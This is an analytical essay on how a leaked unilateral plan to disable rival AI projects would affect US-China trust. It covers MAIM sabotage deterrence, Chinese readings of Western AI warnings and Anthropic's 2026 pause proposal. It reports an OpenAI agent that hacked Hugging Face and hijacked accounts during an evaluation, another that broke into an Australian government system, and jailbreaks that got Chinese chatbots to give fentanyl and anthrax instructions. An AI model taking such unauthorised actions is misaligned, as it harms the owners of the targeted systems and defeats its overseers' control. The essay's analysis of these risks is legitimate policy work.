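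Another commenter, who had worked on hardware and software systems, doubted that anyone could build the necessary tools unnoticed. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably took two states to create, and by the commenter's estimate it destroyed perhaps a tenth of the machines. It had one known target, whereas a pivotal act has to reach every rival. Anything more exotic than hacking needs factories, custom machinery and contractors. Even ordinary components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, and some took a year during the chip shortage at the time. Competitors would wonder about the enormous new building, and technicians would brag about their work when drunk. AI has become much better at hacking since 2022, so the Stuxnet comparison may be out of date, but the point about factories and contractors still applies.

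These objections weaken Wentworth's estimate but do not refute it. An act that requires the strength to hold off every government is much harder than one that requires only a clever piece of code, and Wentworth did not show that an act of the second kind exists. If none does, the unilateral route loses most of its advantage, and the damage it does to trust starts to matter.

A third commenter suggested that no company need plan a pivotal act. People could instead spread a norm that a responsible team should perform one if it happens to become able to. This would leave no secret budget or timetable to leak, but it would cast suspicion on every laboratory whose staff might hold the norm, and no laboratory could disprove that suspicion by opening its files.

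### How a plan gets out

Critch was writing about companies. A state can classify documents, prosecute leakers and hunt for spies, but its AI project would depend on the same researchers, software and buildings. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) considered it implausible that American laboratories could keep their work from a rival superpower. They wrote that an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and China could pressure those who visit home to talk before letting them leave. Removing these researchers would drive talent abroad, and Hendrycks and his coauthors thought that closing every other route for spies could take years and make the United States less competitive.

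What a rival learns depends on how it finds out. A former employee can describe what people intended and how seriously they took it, but may have a grudge, or may have mistaken a joke for a policy. Critch had heard jokes that were hard to interpret, including one that a laboratory should "melt all the chip fabs". A foreign officer reading a transcript could not ask the speaker whether the remark was serious.

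Intercepted messages can be much better evidence, because they may contain a date, a target list and the name of whoever gave approval. But a government that publishes them reveals that it can read the other side's messages. It may prefer to say nothing, harden its own data centres and refuse to make any deal. The planners would see their talks stall without knowing why, and could not explain or apologise for a plan they did not know the other side had found.

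In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues described it as a desert compound that anyone with a satellite could watch. Satellite images would show how large the compound was and how quickly it was growing, but not what its owners meant to do with the result.

Even a detected attempt, seemingly the least ambiguous case, may leave the rival unable to tell who sent the malicious code it found on its own machines, or whether anyone sent it deliberately.

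### Malfunction or attack?

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify the AI model behind an intrusion. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous system had spent a weekend moving through its internal computers. From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company reconstructed the timeline and identified the stolen credentials. But when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the intrusion. The disclosure described an "attacker" who was bound by no usage policy, and the company reported the incident to law enforcement.

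Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the hack during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). Others in the industry wanted to know how the system had justified its actions, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August, though OpenAI had still not disclosed everything (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three weeks later, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts and probed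 Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as May (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*).

This was not a unilateral AI plan. Hugging Face had the complete log and was on good enough terms with OpenAI to accept its account. But the operators of a Chinese state data centre in the same position would have gone several days without an explanation before an American company assured them that it was an accident. Two months later, they would have learned of earlier probing that looked just like reconnaissance. A real saboteur would also call the operation a malfunction, so the assurance would be worth little without access to the company's internal records.

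### Whose plan is it?

If the rival does trace a plan to a company, it has to decide whether the government was involved. Analysts often skip this step. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats the United States and China as single actors, which he considers somewhat accurate for China. He acknowledges that private companies make many of the key decisions in America, but expects Washington to play a larger role if China starts attacking AI projects. Leading Chinese AI companies have to help their government whenever it asks, so Chinese officials may assume that American companies do too.

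A careful rival would ask whether the plan needed anything that only a state can provide. A company could break into a competitor's servers with its own staff and computers, but it could expect to disable every major data centre in China and survive the response only if it had overwhelming technology or was counting on the American armed forces. So the more ambitious the plan, the harder it would be for the rival to believe that the American government knew nothing about it.

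The government's behaviour afterwards would also be evidence of whether it had approved the plan. Arresting the planners, seizing the models and letting foreign inspectors read the files would be risky for a government that had secretly approved it, because the files might reveal that approval. Quietly renewing the company's defence contracts would suggest complicity. Most responses would fall between these, since even an innocent government would have military secrets to protect on the same servers.

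A convincing denial would only partly repair the damage. A government that didn't know about the plan has shown that it does not control its AI companies, so a rival has little reason to trust its promise to limit AI development. Even if the rival believed Washington had acted in good faith, it might still decide not to sign an agreement.

Who approved the plan matters less when a rival is considering self-defence. A company able to disable Chinese AI would be dangerous to China whether or not the White House had been told. A rival that thinks this way has more drastic options than leaving the talks.

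### Sabotage as the likely response

Hendrycks and colleagues called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. They argue that if one state races to build superintelligence, it could lose control of it and endanger every other state, or keep control and perhaps gain weapons that put the others at its mercy. Because both outcomes threaten a rival's survival, they expect the rival to try to disable the project before it is finished.

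*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that "rumors alone can spark fears" that a rival is making a bid for dominance. A state with such fears could begin by spying on the rival's project, then move to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to corrupt the training data or quietly degrade the model. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, missile strikes on data centres and, as a last resort, wider hostilities. Defence is difficult because burying a data centre can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and saboteurs could get in during construction. The paper concludes that this threat of mutual sabotage, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is already the default condition between the AI superpowers and needs only recognition by both sides, not a treaty.

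If they are right, the usual account understates the consequences of exposure. The planner would risk losing the AI project itself as well as its seat at the talks, and would possibly risk a war. Wentworth's comparison would also have to include these risks, since a unilateral act succeeds only if no rival sabotages it first.

MAIM also makes it less shocking to discover a sabotage plan. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, pointed out that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, even when little is at stake. If both governments assume this, finding a plan to disable a data centre reveals almost nothing about whether the other side wants dominance. A state could use the same code to sabotage its rivals whether it wanted to prevent a monopoly, as under MAIM, or secure one, as in a pivotal act. Critics at RAND, an American research organisation,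 called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and the threat is self-defence. Someone planning a pivotal act would likewise call it self-defence against reckless AI projects.

Evidence about the planner's own AI programme would distinguish the two readings. A government that prepares sabotage is at least behaving like a deterrer if it also accepts limits on itself, whereas secretly racing ahead fits the pretext reading.

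Estimates of how likely a rival is to carry out the sabotage rest on judgement. Delaney put the probability at about 70 per cent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thought it about 60 per cent likely to delay American AI by at least six months through attacks. If it did both, he thought the United States about 60 per cent likely to back down. The probability of the whole sequence is therefore roughly 25 per cent. Most people will want to quote the probability of the first two steps, which is 42 per cent, because it covers serious sabotage regardless of how the United States responds. Minor sabotage would be more likely. Delaney thought China might hold back, among other reasons, because it feared retaliation or believed it could catch up, especially if it could keep stealing American models.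 He also noted that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods lead to superintelligence, so they might not recognise a bid for dominance.

### Seeing a bid for dominance

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) developed that last difficulty into an objection to MAIM as a whole. Sabotage deters only if states can tell when a rival is close to superintelligence, and Arnold thought they would often raise false alarms or miss real progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new model design that needed few chips and left nothing visible to satellites. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far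 less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials from two US administrations said it had surprised them.

AI progress is hard to monitor because a breakthrough could come and go before anyone had a clear picture of it, and because the work is spread across many laboratories. At least a dozen American laboratories were working on frontier models when Arnold wrote. He thought spying was easier for China, because Western laboratories had lax security and China's own system was closed. Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to steal its secrets and win. Each side might conclude that the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and that it should therefore attack first.

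Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but blamed the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They said states would spy on each other and misjudge what they saw even without MAIM, which at least includes remedies such as agreed escalation steps, talks about which activities would provoke a response, and inspections. They also expected the run-up to superintelligence to last months or years, leaving time to react, and argued that a threat can deter without a precise threshold.

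They are right about the source of the danger, but that does little to reduce it. If rivals can't see each other's projects clearly, a real plan may stay hidden until it is too late to stop, and rivals may accuse a government that has no plan of having one. The remedies depend on cooperation, which would be harder to get after a plan was discovered.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggested a test that a rival could apply from outside. Under it, a state that hardens its AI projects, refuses transparency and ignores warnings has given ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. A government preparing a pivotal act would fit that description, but a frightened one could too, because a government that has just read about plans to sabotage its data centres has strong reasons to move them underground and keep foreigners out.

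## How do people in China read Western warnings about AI?

The effect of a leaked plan in China would depend on what people there already make of American warnings about AI. Chinese sources contain at least four readings:

- The warning is sincere, and the person giving it really does expect AI to escape human control.
- The warning is a commercial tactic, which an AI company uses to look powerful or to get cheaper competitors banned.
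- The warning is a means of containing China, because it gives Washington a respectable reason to withhold chips and technology.
- The warning is a bid to write the world's rules, so that other countries must follow standards drawn up by Americans.

Some people in China read Western warnings about AI as an excuse to contain China, and others as a bid to write the rules for AI. Both groups see the warnings as a pretext. Those who see a commercial motive instead suspect a company of greed. That suspicion does less harm to an agreement, because Beijing can negotiate with Washington whatever it thinks of a company's motives.

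One person can hold several of these views at once. Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the Beijing think tank that warned in May 2026 about loss of control over AI. In an October essay, *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？* ("Why cling to the old thinking of rivalry in a new age of intelligence?"), Li (2026) accused the United States of using export controls and exclusive clubs of rule-makers to entrench its technological hegemony. The essay also lists the possible loss of control over general AI among the dangers that no country can manage alone.

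### Who speaks for the leadership

In July 2026, Xi Jinping called on the world to "ensure that AI is always under human control" while opposing "overstretching the national security concept". Thorbecke (2026) concluded in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Chinese officials have watched Washington justify blacklists and export controls in the name of national security, and fear that AI safety will be used the same way. Xi's words are the best available evidence of the official position, but they don't show which of the two concerns matters more to him.

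*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security published an essay in September naming six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. A security minister has little obvious reason to fake a worry about the Communist Party's survival. But a government can worry a lot about losing power and much less about human extinction, and Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development at about the same time.

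Official Chinese statements about AI are harder to interpret because *anquan* means both safety and security. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) pointed out that the word can cover anything from a rogue AI to a chatbot that discusses forbidden politics. In July 2024 a major Party plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety. The drafters put that clause beside others on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind. However, an official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy but did not explicitly mention the extreme risks that worry Western researchers.

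Among sources below the leadership, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, deserves the most attention. Officials often use it to signal policy thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Global Times, a nationalist tabloid in the People's Daily group, is a weaker guide to policy. Its columnists can be ruder than a ministry would be, so their columns are better evidence of what the Party tolerates than of what it has decided.

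Professors have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States, where company executives dominate the debate. Sheehan noted that Chinese academics fill the government's advisory bodies. They still have to respect the Party's guidelines, and some repeat messages they are told to repeat. But they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, treats what they choose to say as some indication of what they believe. Technology media are the weakest evidence about the leadership and probably the best about what engineers and ordinary enthusiasts read.

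### Duff's study of four Western essays

Calvin Duff studied those media during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays, and published his findings in AI Frontiers on 18 May 2026 as *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*. All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years and discuss rivalry between the United States and China. *Superintelligence Strategy* is the paper that proposed MAIM. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines a race between the two countries. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out the dangers of powerful AI and describes the Communist Party as one of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues for preserving American dominance through a Manhattan Project for AI, which makes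 it close to a public unilateral plan.

The pretext reading does not appear to be universal in China. Of the sources that summarised these essays, 85 per cent took no position on them, and Duff found the general tone serious and sympathetic. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, AI Era, an account with millions of followers on the messaging service WeChat, published an earnest summary that called him "gentle and elegant", even though he is one of the most vocal American supporters of chip export controls against China. Duff estimated that coverage of his essay and of *AI 2027* reached more than a million readers each, and that coverage of the other two reached hundreds of thousands.

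The Chinese coverage often left out competition between the United States and China. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The figure was 60 per cent for coverage of *AI 2027* and 18 per cent for coverage of Amodei's essay. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news service, published nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the CCP as a threat. Duff doubted that the state had ordered these cuts, because the original essays were freely accessible in China and some Chinese writers discussed the hostile passages openly. He thought it more likely that editors were censoring themselves, or that they expected their readers to care more about technology than geopolitics.

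The study shows that people in China by no means automatically read Western warnings about AI as a pretext, but the cuts make it weaker evidence of goodwill than the 85 per cent figure suggests. Many readers responded politely to a version of Amodei's essay that left out his criticism of their government, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to the whole essay. Neutral coverage also does not show what the writer thought, since an editor can summarise an argument without believing it.

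Duff's sample also provides little evidence about officials. Among institutions with state ties, he found only that The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of the essays and that a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. He published before Chinese state media turned against Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

If a unilateral plan were exposed, Chinese editors would have a reason to print what they had left out. Readers who knew Amodei as a thoughtful man worried about the future might learn about the plan and his views on their government in the same week. Each would make the other look worse, even if he had nothing to do with the plan. Chinese negotiators would be less surprised by his views, because they and their advisers can read the English originals.

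### The pretext reading in state media

Since at least early 2025, Chinese state media have treated American talk about dangerous AI as a cover for containing China, though they were responding mostly to talk about China's AI. On 6 March that year, Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025), a column by People's Daily senior editor Ding Gang, compared such talk with CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology exports to communist countries during the Cold War. It also mocked the idea that China's progress in AI must lead to war. Three weeks later, after the United States had added more than 50 companies based in China to its export control list, Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) accused Washington of trying to create a "technological iron curtain". Neither article denies that AI could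 be dangerous or even cause human extinction.

More senior Chinese sources then took up the phrase "iron curtain". In June 2026 People's Daily, the Party's own newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, used both phrases in a Newsweek interview at the end of September and proposed that the two countries "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (ChinaTechNews, *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). Since the newspaper and the ambassador used the same words three months apart, they were probably following an agreed line, which accepts that AI needs brakes but objects to Americans keeping the technology for themselves.

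Chinese-language commentary that summer was less diplomatic. On 17 July the news site Guancha published an interview with Gao Zhikai, a well-known commentator on international affairs, titled *要对美国“人工智能霸凌”说“不”* (Gao, 2026). Gao urged China to say no to American "AI bullying" and said the United States had used the chip war to try to shut China out of the AI revolution. He thought China's survival might depend on playing its full part in AI. On 13 August the state-run site China.com.cn published *警惕个别美企为私利扰动全球AI合作* (2026), whose title is a warning about certain American companies that disrupt global AI cooperation for private gain. Global Times repeated this commercial reading in September when it dismissed Amodei's latest proposals for restricting China.

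*中国AI威胁论* (Xie Hui, 2026), published on China.com.cn on 30 September, is the most careful Chinese statement of the containment reading. Its subtitle accuses Washington of pursuing exclusion in the name of safety. Xie, an assistant researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank, complained of a double standard. Reuters had presented China's humanoid robots as preparation for war while acknowledging that it had found no evidence of armed ones in active units, and the US Army was exploring military humanoids too. Xie asked whether people should judge a risk by how someone uses a technology or by who has it. Xie argued that stories about the Chinese threat justify restrictions and that the wish for restrictions creates demand for more such stories, which leads to a wider technology blockade and less room for talks on safety.

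Much of this is reasonable. American officials have openly linked AI policy to keeping the lead, so a Chinese analyst has public grounds to suspect their motives. Xie also accepted that military AI brings dangers, including miscalculation and escalation, and wanted the leading countries to agree on common rules. The commentary is less convincing about China's own record, which it uncritically presents as a steady series of position papers and safety frameworks.

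The view that Western warnings are a bid to write the rules for AI usually appears within complaints about containment. On 30 August, with official AI talks approaching, Yuyuan Tantian's writers demanded that Washington first prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. They also insisted that all the participants together draw a clear line between genuine security threats and "mere technological competition". According to Sheehan, Chinese officials have long worried about being cut out of international rule-making, which he thought might be one reason China signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. The worry also helps to explain why China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

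A month after its list of demands, the same account took a milder tone. Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) was published on 1 October, a week after Xi's state visit to Washington. It discussed picking the "low-hanging fruit" of cooperation, such as a channel for reporting AI incidents and keeping AI away from terrorists. It attributed disagreements about safety partly to vocabulary and emphasis, and suggested that Americans ask whether AI could devastate human society, while the Chinese side concentrates on specific risks that arise in use.

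State television was equally receptive. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a current affairs programme about a possible turning point in AI relations between China and the US, aired on 5 October. It showed Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, saying that no country wants AI to take over, and comparing this with Washington and Moscow's shared interest in avoiding nuclear war. The programme's examples of AI going wrong included an American military chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo and an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government system. Embarrassing American incidents like these make it easier for a Chinese broadcaster to take AI risk seriously.

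The change in state media's tone between August and October followed the diplomatic calendar. Its coverage is therefore a poor measure of officials' trust, though it shows fairly well how much trust they want the public to see.

### Chinese experts who fear a catastrophe

Some influential people in China worry about AI for reasons that have little to do with American companies. Among the best placed is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chaired an expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021 the committee included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control" in a set of ethical norms. Two years later Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative containing almost the same words. The committee's concern had appeared in national policy, though this doesn't prove that Xue persuaded Xi.

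Xue told People's Daily in July 2026 that loss of control was the most worrying kind of AI risk, according to a translation in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy. He was especially concerned that AI might enter a cycle of improving itself without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it would become. He called this "a stage that must be avoided". Xue also praised Xi's vision at some length and said there was little reason to expect more from the United States. Someone interviewed by the Party's newspaper would be unlikely to say the opposite, so the praise is weaker evidence of his own views than the warning is.

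Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, went further in a 2023 speech, warning that in the long term AI could replace humankind and cause its extinction. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes the speech in its 2026 collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. In April 2026 Xue and Zeng joined a panel on existential risk hosted by US Senator Bernie Sanders, and a commentary about the panel spread across several Chinese websites.

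Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who helped to found Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, has argued publicly for Chinese and American experts to work together on AI risk. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, takes a similar position. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an essay on building AI safety together, Xiao (2026) wrote that the two countries were beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. Her evidence included recent public remarks about artificial general intelligence by Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, who both stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. But in an article for China-US Focus in March 2026, she criticised American policy for turning questions of technology into questions of security.

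Chinese scientists disagree about what to do. Gao Wen, who runs a major AI laboratory and once led a study session on AI for the Politburo, co-wrote a 2021 paper predicting that an AI able to improve itself would bring catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. By 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines with still rudimentary intelligence. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so warnings from Chinese scientists can also be read as commercially motivated.

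*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives a good reason to doubt that the scientists' warnings are a performance for foreigners. Most of the statements it collects come from speeches to Chinese audiences or posts on Chinese platforms, and nobody promoted them in English, so Americans were unlikely to hear them. The essay allows that some scientists talk about AI safety to join an international class of far-sighted visionaries, particularly those who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance.

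### Doubts about Beijing's own commitments

Even if Chinese scientists are sincere about AI safety, their government may not be. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argued in July 2025 that Westerners were imagining an agreement on AI safety that did not exist. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies had signed a safety pledge that looked much like Western ones. Ten of them also contributed to government standards that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. The standards list 31 main risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

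Colville later reported for the China Media Project that he had tricked DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba model into giving accurate instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax, using a method OpenAI had long since blocked. He wondered why a country so devoted to regulating AI had not fixed such a basic problem. He also found a commentary by an official expert that said a new Chinese safety framework would help to "gain international trust" and prepare Chinese AI to expand abroad.

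The chatbot tests date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested, but safety reporting is still patchy. Thorbecke cited a finding by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. Concordia also found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, so research seems to be growing faster than companies' willingness to report results.

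Colville has shown that political control comes first in Chinese regulation and that companies neglected some ordinary precautions, but the leadership may still worry about losing control of AI. A government obsessed with control might fear that more than most. His suspicion that Beijing uses safety to win markets resembles the Chinese suspicion that Western warnings are a pretext. If someone exposed a Chinese plan to disable American AI projects, Americans who share his suspicion would feel vindicated, and Sheehan and others who saw Chinese and Western concerns converging would struggle to defend that view.

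### What an exposed plan would change

If an American plan were exposed, it would do more than anything else to strengthen the view that Western warnings about AI are meant to contain China. Xie Hui asked whether a danger depends on how people use a technology or on who has it. A plan to shut down every Chinese project, however carefully its engineers worked, would imply that the danger depends on who has the technology. Yuyuan Tantian's writers demanded a distinction between security threats and competition, but the planners would be treating all competition as a threat.

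A unilateral plan would probably weaken the view that the warnings are marketing, because a company that exaggerates danger to sell software does not normally prepare to fight several governments. People could still believe the warnings are sincere, but a genuine fear of extinction would not make the planners any easier to trust. Suspicion about the motives behind proposed rules would change less, though officials might start to see the rules as a way to slow China down until the plan was ready.

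A unilateral American plan would do the most damage inside China to Xue, Fu, Xiao, Zeng and others who have argued for working with Americans. They could still argue that AI is dangerous, but their case for cooperation would be much weaker. Opponents could quote an old Party saying that Sheehan often encountered in discussions of AI, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and add that the United States had just proved it. China would probably compromise by continuing its own safety research but sharing less of it.

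If the leadership kept its discovery quiet, perhaps to protect a coming summit, ministries might stop taking Xue and Xiao's advice, and the two might never learn why.

Engineers would matter too, because any limit on AI would need their cooperation. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of it. Liu expected AI to match his skill at writing code within a year, and mourned it. He kept working because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped, and because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. He asked readers to guess what society would look like if Anthropic controlled it forever. He was only imagining an American company with a permanent lead then. Documents showing that someone had planned such a lead would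 make it much harder to persuade him to slow down.

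## What happened in 2026 when calls to slow AI came with measures to keep the US ahead?

Liu published his post on 13 September 2026. A day earlier, Dario Amodei wrote on his website that AI companies should slow down and that the United States should tighten the controls that keep advanced chips out of China. Several times that year, he or Anthropic had asked for both more caution with AI and measures to keep America ahead. These events resemble the exposure of a unilateral plan, but are milder because they involved no sabotage or secrecy. They show how people in China reacted when a warning about AI and a bid for advantage came from the same source.

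### A lead in May and a pause in June

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published while Trump was in Beijing, describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic hoped for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Chinese companies sell AI to hardly anyone except a few autocracies. In the other, China has nearly caught up, and its government uses AI for repression at home and hacking abroad. To secure the American lead, Anthropic asked Washington to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese laboratories from using foreign data centres, and punish distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

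Safety was one argument for keeping the US ahead. Anthropic expected that in a close race, companies in both countries would release models without proper precautions, and governments would be reluctant to regulate them. It also thought Chinese laboratories were less careful. When a common method was used to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model had complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic supported talks with Chinese experts, but thought their prospects were best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

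Keeping the US ahead may help it win concessions, but is unlikely to make a rival trust an agreement. If China were two years behind, it would have more reason to accept American terms but less reason to expect the US to keep them, which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem.

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", though many people thought it was calling for an immediate halt. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the proposal required well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, with some way of checking on one another, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind. The pause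 would therefore need China's willing cooperation, but three weeks earlier Anthropic had asked Washington to hold China back in AI.

Within days, Amodei returned to the subject of the lead in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. He thought a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Ideally, he wrote, every country would eventually join the coalition. If not, its members would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression". The technology site The Decoder ran the headline *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and Chinese state media used the phrase "Cold War playbook" three months later.

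On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers and protested that competing models could do the same things. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as to Chinese hackers. Because it restricted access by nationality, regardless of intended use, a Chinese analyst could cite it as proof that Washington cares mainly about who has the technology. But the order also hurt the American company that talks most about safety, which makes it less likely that the government was using that company as a front.

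### What Fudan's researchers made of the pause

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published their analysis five days after the order. They first considered Anthropic's financial interests. On 1 June, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion, the company had confidentially filed papers for a share listing, and it proposed the pause three days later. Anthropic distinguishes itself from competitors largely by its reputation for safety, so reminding investors of that reputation just before the listing could raise the share price. The company's evidence of danger might also impress investors. For example, it disclosed that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it was adding to its own software. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing new models and did not clearly promise to slow down as much as everyone else. The researchers also noted that Amodei had not signed the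 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

The warning's timing is suggestive, but it does not show that the warning was insincere. Anthropic had been warning about AI for years before it had any shares to list, and telling investors that its main product may have to stop could deter them from buying. Amodei said in September that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". That could be why he changed his mind, but someone promoting a listing could have given the same explanation.

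Much of the suspicion about Anthropic's financial motives came from Americans. Fudan University quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accusing Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, thought the company wanted to suppress cheaper open-source models, and the AI specialist Gary Marcus called its report a "bait and switch". Chinese researchers could find reasons to doubt Anthropic in this American criticism. Two days earlier, Fudan University had published a similar analysis of Amodei's June essay, describing his proposals as partly "a strategic instrument for building corporate credibility".

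The Fudan researchers' points about national security are more serious. Claude was the first frontier model that the US government authorised for its classified networks. Anthropic forbids its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop those limits. The researchers replied that the limits mainly protect Americans and leave most foreign military and intelligence work untouched. This slightly understates the weapons rule, since armies would use most such weapons abroad. They also cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. A government worried about sabotage should care much more about those engineers than about the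 share price. Their presence shows that the company would help its government attack somebody's computers, though it doesn't reveal a plan to attack Chinese AI projects.

Their remaining objection was that nobody could verify a pause. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a company can train a model out of sight in a private data centre, and no agreed standard or independent body exists for inspections. New models appear every few weeks or months, so negotiators might spend years limiting technology that was already out of date. In May eight American companies had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The researchers added that no pause could cover all the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also developing AI.

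The Fudan researchers were right about hidden training, but their other points are weaker. Few of those thousands of groups have enough chips to train the most advanced models, and a company can run a finished model on a classified network without training one there. In any case, a pause would be just as hard to check if Anthropic's motives were pure, so someone could accept everything the researchers wrote about verification and still think Amodei was sincere.

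### Why Amodei wanted a slowdown and chip controls together

Early in September the US government accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). China replied that the US was trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly. Amodei published his essay a few days later.

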